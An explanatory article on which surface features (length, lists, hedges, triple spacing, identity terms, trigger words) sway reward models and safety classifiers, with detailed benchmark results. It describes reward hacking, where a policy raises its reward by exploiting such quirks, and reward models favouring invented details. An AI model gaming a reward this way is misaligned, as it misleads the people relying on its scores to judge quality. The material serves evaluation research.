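# Which surface features decide the verdicts of reward models and safety classifiers

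## What are reward models and safety classifiers, and what is a surface feature?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number rating how good the response is. A safety classifier is a neural network that takes a prompt, a response or both and returns a label, usually "safe" or "unsafe". Companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use reward models mostly during training, to steer what the language model learns to write, and safety classifiers mostly after release, to stop it from answering dangerous requests. Both replace human judgement, which would be far too slow and expensive to collect for every response, and both learn mainly from labelled examples. Training adjusts the network until its outputs fit the examples, but the network can fit them by relying on properties that have little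 to do with quality or danger, such as the length of an answer or a single alarming word.

### How a reward model learns from preferences

Early rewards for translation and summarisation systems were based on how many words the generated text shared with a reference text. Some systems ended up producing clumsy text that scored very well, as Gehrmann recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025). Researchers introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback for games and robots in 2017, and by 2020 they had applied it to summarisation, where it replaced the word count with a network trained on people's choices.

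Reward models are trained on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels come from human annotators, a prompted language model, or both. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the reward model is a language model adapted to output a number. The model produces an output at every token (a word or a piece of one), but developers use only the number at the last token of the response.

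To get from scores to a prediction about preferences, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

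loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the prompt is "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" and the annotator chose one of two answers. The table shows the loss for four possible pairs of scores.

| Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Gap | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
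| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Adding 100 to every score would leave the last three columns unchanged, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the zero of the scale therefore has no meaning, so a score of 4.2 can't be interpreted on its own. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences, and recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs kept out of training, its calibration and its downstream effects.

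The formula does not include the annotator's reason for choosing an answer. Suppose the chosen answer about leaves explains the breakdown of chlorophyll and is also twice as long as the rejected one. A network can widen the score gap on this pair, and so lower the loss, by scoring either explanations or long answers higher. Only pairs in which the two properties don't occur together, such as a short answer with the explanation and a long one without it, can distinguish the two rules. Real preference data often reinforce the wrong rule. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) attributes the stylistic bias of its reward model to both the data and the learning process, because length and formatting predicted the chosen response in the training pairs and training found a solution that exploits them.

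### What developers do with the scores

Reward models are mainly used to train a policy, the language model whose responses they score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a widespread method in which the policy generates a group of responses to one prompt and the reward model scores each of them. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If four responses score 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 5.0, the average is 2.0, so only the last one becomes more likely. The reward can instead come from an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade responses, or, for tasks such as mathematics or code, from a program that checks the answer. Preference reward models remain attractive for open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer.

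Developers usually add a penalty that limits how far training can move the policy from a reference model. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses a common form of this objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does not depend on whether a gain in reward came from better answers or from a quirk in the scores. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward by exploiting such a quirk.

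Best-of-n selection is a simpler use that requires no further training. The language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If sixteen responses are about equally good, a small bonus for bulleted lists is enough to decide which one wins. The same procedure also produces training data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a common way to build preference pairs, which is to sample N responses, take the best as chosen, and take either the worst or a random other one as rejected. When a model picks the responses, its biases enter the labels used to train the next reward model.

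### How a safety classifier learns, and its two errors

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, learns from individually labelled texts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a dataset of more than 1.19 million prompts and responses, some labelled by people and some synthetic. Several Qwen models voted on the labels for unannotated texts, with a small hand-labelled set as the reference. So a good part of what such a classifier learns to flag is what earlier language models labelled unsafe.

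A safety classifier's arithmetic resembles that of a reward model. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that computes one raw score for "safe" and one for "unsafe" and converts the two into probabilities that add up to 1. The main part of its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If the classifier gives a text an 80% chance of being unsafe, this part of the loss is 0.22 when the label is "unsafe" and 1.61 when it is "safe". Unlike a reward model's score, the output is meaningful for a single text, because the classifier must judge each text without a second one for comparison.

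That verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm (or false positive) is a safe text that the classifier labels unsafe, and a miss (or false negative) is an unsafe text that it labels safe. *TRACE* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as a share of all safe texts and the miss rate as a share of all unsafe texts. For example, a classifier that flags 50 of 1,000 safe prompts and misses 10 of 100 unsafe ones has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%.

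Developers can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the probability above which a text counts as unsafe. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two ways of choosing it. One is to pick the threshold that best balances catching unsafe texts against sparing safe ones. The other is to pick the highest threshold that still catches every unsafe text in the available data. The mix of training examples also affects this balance. When the Qwen Team raised the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1 to 2:1, the classifier changed its label for some borderline texts from unsafe to safe.

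Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates why classifier errors matter. The company put separate classifiers in front of the model to hand flagged requests to a less capable one. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they fired in under 5% of sessions on average. For biology, the company deliberately accepted many false alarms and blocked almost every query, because a miss could help someone build a weapon. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it on new data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. It says the new version still generally fires on harmful content, but gives no miss rate.

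### Surface features, spurious features and shortcuts

A surface feature is a property of a text's form or wording, such as its length, its use of bullet points or hedges, or the presence of a particular word. Sometimes surface features are what matters, since a user who asks for a list should get one. A feature is spurious when it predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to what the label is supposed to measure.

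The Qwen Team paired the unsafe prompt "How to make a bomb" with the safe prompt "How to make a cake" so that its classifier would not learn to treat the verb "make", a surface feature, as a sign of danger. The pair does prevent this, but a classifier could still get both prompts right by flagging every text that contains "bomb". To make that rule fail, the data would also need safe prompts about bombs, such as a question about the history of bomb disposal.

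A rule like "flag every text containing 'bomb'" is a shortcut because it relies on a spurious feature, which works on the training data but fails once the feature no longer correlates with the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that researchers use "spurious" and "shortcut" largely as synonyms, though "spurious" tends to refer to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model picks up easily. The distinction is useful because a dataset can contain a spurious feature that a given network never uses. Whether the network uses it depends on how often the feature gives the right label (its predictivity) and how easily the network can extract it (its availability).

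Researchers first worked these ideas out on image and language classifiers, years before reward models were common. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the standard example, in which a commercial image-recognition system labelled cows correctly on alpine pastures but failed to detect one on a beach. Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It misidentified the animal in 19% of new pictures from familiar camera locations and 41% of pictures from unfamiliar ones. Background probably explains only part of this gap, because when they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rate still rose from 8% at familiar locations to 20% at unfamiliar ones. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes a similar problem in language classifiers. In a popular dataset of sentence pairs,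 negation words were correlated with the label "contradiction", so a classifier could guess the label from the negation alone.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a shortcut passes any test that comes from the same source as the training data, and that only systematically different data can expose it. The usual check on a reward model, its accuracy on held-out preference pairs, has this weakness. If longer answers tend to win in the training pairs, they tend to win in the held-out pairs too, so a reward model that partly measures length will appear to judge answers well.

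### Measuring reliance with a counterfactual pair

A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when only that feature changes. Researchers measure it by comparing the model's outputs for two texts that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that feature. Two such texts are called a counterfactual pair, and they are hard to make.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used the language model GPT-4o for the rewriting, and one of their film reviews shows how this can mislead. They had added typing errors to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. One review opened "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and a reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to begin with a consonant ("Great to see some of my favorite stars"), and the score rose to −5.6. The rewrite also corrected the typing errors, so the two-point rise can't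 be attributed to the change of opening letter alone.

But GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. So the researchers had it rewrite the rewrite, back to "It was great to see some", now without the errors, and the score stayed at −5.6. The two clean versions have different openings but the same score, so the estimated effect of the first letter is zero for this review. The first and last versions differ only in spelling and two commas, but their scores are 2.0 points apart, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to an 88% predicted preference for the clean version. Averaging the difference between the two rewrites over many reviews gives the average effect of the feature. The double rewrite works because both texts being compared have been through the same rewriter, so its side effects tend to cancel.

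Separating a surface feature from content matters most for length. Long answers often score higher on average than short ones, but this doesn't establish a length bias, because longer answers can contain more. A reply that gives the dose of a medicine, its interactions and the signs of an overdose is longer than one that gives only the dose, and it deserves a better score even from a reward model that ignores length. Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They kept the classifier fixed and increased the share of long reviews in the test set that were positive. The difference in average scores between long and short reviews changed sharply, while the double rewrite's estimate of the length effect stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, comparing averages also gave much larger length effects than the double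 rewrite did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

Their method assumes that the rewriter's unwanted edits do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is plausible for spelling but less so for length, because lengthening a text tends to add content and shortening it removes some. Relying on a surface feature is not always a mistake, either. Hermann and colleagues point out that when a surface feature is correlated with the feature a classifier is meant to detect, a statistically optimal classifier will use the surface feature to some degree, so they count only reliance beyond that as bias.

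RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, provides a more telling test because it can set style against correctness. It contains correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate versions. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on unmodified data picked the correct answer in 87.6% of pairs when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted. When the incorrect answer was, the model picked the correct one in 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. The test doesn't separate the effects of length and formatting, but the extra length of a correct answer cannot explain a preference for the incorrect one.

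## Which surface features do reward models favour?

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can outweigh correctness in a reward model's verdicts. Its prompts cover chat, mathematics, programming and safety. Each has a correct and an incorrect response, and every response is written in three styles. Except for harmful replies to dangerous prompts, GPT-4o wrote both responses, so a reward model could not identify the correct one by recognising the stronger language model.

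GPT-4o tends to write long answers in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists. The researchers had it remove the markup to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that version to make a short one. For the chat prompts, a correct answer averages 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 without it and 40 when summarised. Three versions of the correct answer and three of the incorrect one make nine pairings, which fall into Easy, Normal and Hard groups.

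| | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that responded only to correctness would be equally accurate in all three groups. One that always scored the more elaborate answer higher would get every Easy pair right, about half of the Normal pairs and none of the Hard ones. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best on average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy pairs, 74.7% on Normal pairs and 46.6% on Hard pairs. On Hard pairs in mathematics and code it scored 28.4% and 30.7%, so it usually rated the wrong, more elaborately styled answer higher.

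In one of their examples, a decisive error barely changed a reward model's score. The model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding an empty closing clause, "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", to the wrong sentence then raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. A developer who keeps the top-scoring response would always choose the padded wrong answer over the right one, even though the Bradley–Terry formula gives it only a 54% probability of being preferred.

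SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, by contrast, penalised elaborate styling, scoring 57.5% on Easy pairs and 69.4% on Hard ones. Some preference for detail is excusable, because the short versions are summaries, and a short correct solution to a mathematics problem may leave out steps that a reader would want.

### Five features, checked against human preferences

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so reward models' verdicts on them have to be compared with people's preferences. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features this way: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. Their examples are all answers to a question about the benefits of exercise. The jargon version uses "hemodynamic homeostasis" where the plain one mentions healthy blood pressure, and the vague version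 makes a series of claims like exercise "supports health".

For each feature, GPT-4o wrote counterfactual pairs for 100 questions, using Reber and colleagues' double rewrite. Four reward models, all trained on one popular preference collection, scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the version with the feature exaggerated higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model and the human majority chose differently.

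Overall, the models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. The features differed a good deal, though:

- **Structure.** Reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked it about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.
- **Length.** Reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, people in 33.7%.
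- **Jargon.** The figures were 47.5% for reward models and 20.9% for people, with miscalibration above 50%.
- **Vagueness.** Reward models chose the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, again with miscalibration above 50%.
- **Sycophancy.** Reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, and still disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs.

For jargon, rates of 47.5% and 20.9% would produce disagreement on 49% of pairs if the reward models' choices were unrelated to people's. The measured disagreement was higher, so the reward models' verdicts on these pairs were close to useless as a guide to what people wanted. The sycophancy result shows why both measures are necessary, since a model can choose flattery as often as people do but on different pairs.

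Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the difference in a feature between two responses correlated with the choice between them, on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices, which means that people mildly disliked the exaggerated features while the reward model clearly favoured them.

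These numbers should be discounted somewhat. Judging by the annotators' agreement scores, all three agreed on only about one length pair in six, compared with more than half of the vagueness pairs, so some of the measured disagreement about length is noise in the human votes. The researchers cast the vagueness votes themselves because the questions were about language technology and needed expertise.

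The pairs also do not perfectly isolate the feature being tested. In the published example for length, the longer answer also mentions cortisol and a recommended 30 minutes a day, and uses a good deal of technical vocabulary. In the published example for vagueness, the vague answer is a series of points with headings and the specific answer is prose, so a reward model that favours structure might score the vague answer higher because of its layout.

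### Length can count for or against an answer

School mathematics gives a cleaner test of length, because a solution can be made longer without changing its answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built three solutions to each question: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a verbose rewrite of the correct one averaging 477. They measured how often five reward models scored each correct version above the incorrect one. A gap between the two rates indicates reliance on length.

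One of the five, DeBERTa, is an older model that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023. The other four are recent and were at or near the top of the field when tested. The table also gives the correlation between score and length among 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, separately for general requests and school mathematics.

| Reward model | Short correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Score–length correlation, general requests | Score–length correlation, mathematics |
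|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.17 | +0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.13 | +0.02 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. Its accuracy rose to 83.7% when the correct solution was verbose because it favoured long solutions, not because it could check the arithmetic. All four newer models became less accurate. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points and preferred a verbose correct solution to a more concise incorrect one only slightly more often than chance. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to an overcorrection, in which developers had curated training data against verbosity. Part of the penalty may be deserved, since a small language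 model wrote the verbose versions and could have introduced errors or confusing detail.

Skywork-Llama-8B penalised verbosity in the controlled mathematics test, but the right-hand columns show that its scores rose slightly with length among candidate answers to general requests. They also show that on RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, scores correlated positively with length for all five models, from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. The RewardBench 2 correlations pool answers to different prompts and don't hold content fixed, so they can't establish that the models rely on length. Tested only on that benchmark, all five models would appear biased towards long answers, although four of them appear biased against long answers on the mathematics triplets. A claim of length bias therefore needs to specify at least the model, the kind of prompt and the direction.

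### Hedges, answer order and the style of particular language models

Expressions of doubt had a more consistent effect. Fein and colleagues compared answers beginning "The answer is" with answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", on four sets of questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A correct answer may well deserve a higher score without the hedge, but an unhedged wrong answer should score lower than a hedged answer, whether the hedged answer is right or wrong.

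Hedging the correct answer cut the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops of 30.6 points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and 27.1 for Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 9.4 points, but it was already near chance. On multiple-choice school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one in only 26.5% of cases. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one above the plain one in 0.7% of cases.

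Reward models penalised hedged wording almost regardless of whether they ranked the correct answer first. On questions where Skywork-Llama-8B had ranked a wrong answer first, it still scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the collection. The penalty therefore does not come mainly from the models identifying the right answer and marking down doubt about it. The one clear exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 62.6% of the time on a collection of questions with plausible wrong answers.

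The order of the options in a question also changed the scores. In one version of this test, the prompt lists four possible answers in a sentence and the response gives one of them. Moving the correct option from first to last leaves the response identical, so rewriting can't introduce other differences. DeBERTa's accuracy on school mathematics was 37.2 points higher when the correct option came last. The newer models generally did better when it came first. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap between the two positions was 24.3 points on school mathematics and zero on a collection of mixed reasoning tasks.

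Fein and colleagues measured how much reward models' accuracy varied across the four answer positions in multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. They reported standard deviations of 2 to 28%, with the highest for DeBERTa on mathematics, although Skywork-Llama-8B was below 1% on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions. Reward models rarely score multiple-choice answers in practice, so this result matters mostly because it shows that a strong reward model's verdict on a fixed answer depends on more than the answer's merits.

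The last feature in their study is harder to pin down. Language models have recognisable styles, and a reward model might score some of them higher than others. To measure how typical a response y to a prompt x is of a language model m, Fein and colleagues computed

s_m = log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y),

which is higher when m finds the text more predictable. Fluent, ordinary text is predictable for every model, so they subtracted the median of the same quantity across nine other language models. What remains is how much more predictable the text is for m than for its peers. They then correlated this remainder with the reward, using 4,800 responses to real user prompts.

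The correlations were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute size, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the strongest correlation for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (0.37). Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to text typical of Llama-2-7B (−0.21). Fein and colleagues interpret this as style contaminating the reward. The evidence is weaker than for hedging, because there are no counterfactual pairs. Responses that resemble Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's might simply be better, and the agreement among five different reward models fits that explanation fairly well. There is also little evidence here that a reward model favours text like that of the language model it was built from. Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.06 with the style of its own base model and 0.17 with that of a Llama model.

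### Searching for features that nobody thought to test

Length, lists and hedges are features that researchers suspected in advance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for unsuspected ones by having language models propose and refine the candidates. They studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that appears above as Skywork-Llama-8B and that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Their search works through one topic at a time, for example questions about political figures:

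1. Several language models answer a set of prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes features that are more common in high-scoring ones. Its instructions do not mention biases, so that it won't simply repeat those already in the literature.
3. A rewriter adds each proposed feature to some answers and removes it from others, with as few other changes as possible. The average difference in reward between the two versions is the feature's effect.
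4. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same versions. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model scores it up and the judge chooses it less than half of the time.
5. The best candidates survive, a language model writes variations on them, and the loop returns to step 3.

Finally, three rewriters repeat the measurement on new prompts, and the researchers discard duplicates and any candidates that people would not mind. Across 20 topics, 17 candidates reached a final test on unseen prompts, and 10 passed it for both the reward model and the judge.

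The strangest feature was triple spacing, which developers would be unlikely to think of checking for. On questions about politics, the reward model tended to score an answer higher when it had three spaces between words instead of one. The search found this feature by accident. A typing error in one of the original answers led to the candidate "contains spelling errors". Spelling errors lowered the reward, as did the next variation, repeated words. Extra spaces, tried next, raised the reward by 0.91 points and led to triple spaces. The judge chose the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The effect appeared for most but not all conversational topics.

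Another candidate was a short, unsourced quotation attributed to a named official, which appeared in answers to questions about events that never happened. This prompted Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy to test invented detail directly. Answers with specific, plausible but false details about the fictitious event scored 2.52 points higher on average, which corresponds to a 93% predicted preference, but the judge chose them in 15.6% of comparisons. The outward signs of fabrication, such as names, quotations and a factual tone, are surface features, though fabrication itself is not. A reward model that cannot check whether an event took place may have little else to base its score on.

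As a check on the method, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also measured familiar formatting features on the same reward model. Over a broad mix of prompts, bold type raised the score by 0.39 points, while emojis lowered it by 2.20 and exclamation marks by 1.02. Lists had no effect over that mix (0.02) but raised the score by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

The search reports only features on which the reward model and the judge disagree, so it misses any feature that misleads both. This matters because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three LLM judges, including an earlier Claude model, also departed from human preferences, most of all on length and vagueness. So the search is better at finding oddities such as triple spacing than habits that language models share.

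*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a related method to an older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 scored pairs of responses, it derived six candidate features, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Elaboration is unsurprising, since this model scored 88.6% on RM-Bench's Easy pairs but 34.9% on its Hard ones. If the model does favour numerical uncertainty, it may treat "about 70% likely" as a sign of expertise and "I'm not entirely sure" as a sign of weakness, although nobody has compared the two phrasings on the same model.

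### Why some preferences survive a paraphrase

In contrast to the findings above, one result seems to show that reward models don't rely on style. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs in which the chosen response meets a particular user's stated needs and the rejected one deliberately avoids them. To check whether reward models were telling the two apart by some stylistic quirk, they had a language model paraphrase every response, changing vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. Across six reward models, the largest change in accuracy was 2.1 percentage points, within the margin of error.

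One of the six was the same Skywork model that scores triple-spaced text higher and hedged answers lower, so a difference between reward models can't explain the conflicting results. The tests differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues held content roughly fixed and exaggerated the style. Ma and colleagues deliberately varied the content and kept the styles close by having one language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write both responses in each pair. Human raters gave the chosen responses about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected responses were also a little less helpful in general, at about 4.4 against 4.9.

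Both findings can hold for the same model. Suppose the gap between two scores is the sum of a part due to content and a part due to style. If bold type adds 0.4 points, it doesn't change which response wins when the content gap is 3 points, but it decides the winner when the content gap is 0.01 points, as it was for Schrödinger's cat. The model can rely on bold type equally in both cases, even though bold type affects the verdict only in the second.

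The paraphrase check is also narrow. It varies wording, but a paraphrase that keeps the meaning tends to keep the relative length of two answers, how specific they are and how much they cover. A reward model that simply preferred the longer response could therefore pass. Accuracy can also stay stable while individual verdicts change, because changes from right to wrong can cancel out changes from wrong to right.

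A further check by Ma and colleagues is evidence against their own conclusion. They trained two simple classifiers to pick out the chosen responses from style alone. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "of", and the other used only measures such as length, sentence length and punctuation. Both scored between 61% and 65%, which the researchers take as a sign that style is not enough. But the six reward models scored only 60% to 68% in the same analysis, so style carried about as much usable information as their scores did. The comparison doesn't prove that the reward models used style, because the classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own pairs.

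Actual training lies between these tests. The candidates for one prompt come from a single policy, so they resemble each other in style more than RM-Bench's pairs do, and they may also be close in quality. Among the 64 candidates per general request that Fein and colleagues scored, the correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value. That still matters when a developer keeps the top scorer. If scores and lengths were normally distributed, the top scorer of 64 would differ from the average candidate by about a quarter of a standard deviation in length. Best-of-n selection applies this shift once, but reinforcement learning applies it at every step, so the shifts accumulate in the same direction.

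## Which surface features decide a safety classifier's verdict?

A single alarming word can make a safety classifier block a harmless text if it pushes the classifier's output over the threshold, whereas a small bonus for bold type changes a reward model's verdict only when two answers are close in quality. Researchers first documented this effect of single words in toxicity classifiers, which detect abusive comments in online discussions.

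### Identity terms and dialect

In 2018 Dixon and colleagues investigated why toxicity classifiers flagged harmless comments that mentioned a group of people. According to the summary in *SS-BERT* (2021), they attributed this to the training data, where identity terms, such as words for a religion or a sexual orientation, appeared much more often in toxic comments than in non-toxic ones. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 toxic comments and 9,000 harmless ones, and "gay" occurs in 60 of the toxic comments and 40 of the harmless ones. A comment picked at random has a 10% chance of being toxic, but a comment containing "gay" has a 60% chance. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) points out that a classifier trained on such data may call "She makes me happy to be gay" abusive because it contains "gay".

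Dixon and colleagues added non-toxic comments with identity terms to even out the distribution. They also proposed measuring the bias on synthetic test sentences, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). *SS-BERT* describes later work in which BERT, a stronger, pretrained language model, still gave identity terms too much weight and neglected the words around them.

Sap and colleagues (2019) found that markers of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or if its author self-identified as African American. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets. All five predicted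 abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English than for Standard American English.

Researchers can only estimate a tweet's dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets, that gives the probability that a tweet belongs to each of four groups. Because the groups' tweets differ, part of the gap between them could come from what people were tweeting about. Another experiment by Sap and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the text the same. When they told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators became significantly less likely to label it offensive.

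So some of the labels were themselves doubtful. The problem with identity terms was different, because an insult containing the word "gay" is toxic, but the data had too few harmless comments with the same word. If annotators mistake a dialect for rudeness, a classifier can reproduce every label and still be biased, and more data labelled in the same way won't help. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) adds that trained models tend to amplify the bias in the annotations.

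### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Classifiers for chatbots have to judge requests as well as insults, and many harmless requests contain violent words. Röttger and colleagues built the standard test for this problem, XSTest, in 2023. Its 250 harmless prompts include questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A classifier that flags any use of "kill" will flag that question.

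Some recent classifiers raise few false alarms on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4.80% for Arbiter, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.00% for its successor, LR-Guard. Over 250 prompts, that is 12 false alarms against 10, a difference of two. Neither classifier was trained on XSTest. LR-Guard's F1 score, which also penalises misses, was 95.26%, so its low false-alarm rate did not come from letting everything through.

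OR-Bench is a set of harmless prompts designed to provoke needless refusals. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a widely used classifier from Meta, rejected 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (2.2%) and 11 of 805 ordinary prompts (1.4%), a difference that could be due to chance. Of two other detectors, one rejected no OR-Bench prompts and the other rejected two. *HE-Guardrail* attributes their low rates to more permissive rules, and Llama Guard stopped more attacks than either.

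Another test, NotInject, uses harmless prompts that contain varying numbers of trigger words, meaning words typical of prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a text to hijack the language model that reads it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives the false-alarm rate for each number of trigger words. The percentages imply 113 prompts in each group.

| Classifier | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
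|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | not given here | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.00% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For Granite, the number rises from 2 prompts to 12. For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard it rises by only a few prompts. The groups also contain different prompts, so those with three trigger words may look more suspicious for other reasons, and features other than the number of trigger words could also mislead a classifier. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to a 2025 study of keyword bias by Tasawong and colleagues, which added many words associated with one label. Adding such words may change what the prompt means, in which case a changed verdict is not an error.

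ShieldGemma, a family of classifiers from Google, also had no false alarms on NotInject, plausibly because it checks for harmful content, and a word like "ignore" is irrelevant to that. But on *TRACE*, which covers prompts, reasoning and final answers, both ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard-2 had far more false alarms than misses. A lack of false alarms on one list of trigger words is weak evidence of how a classifier will respond to another list.

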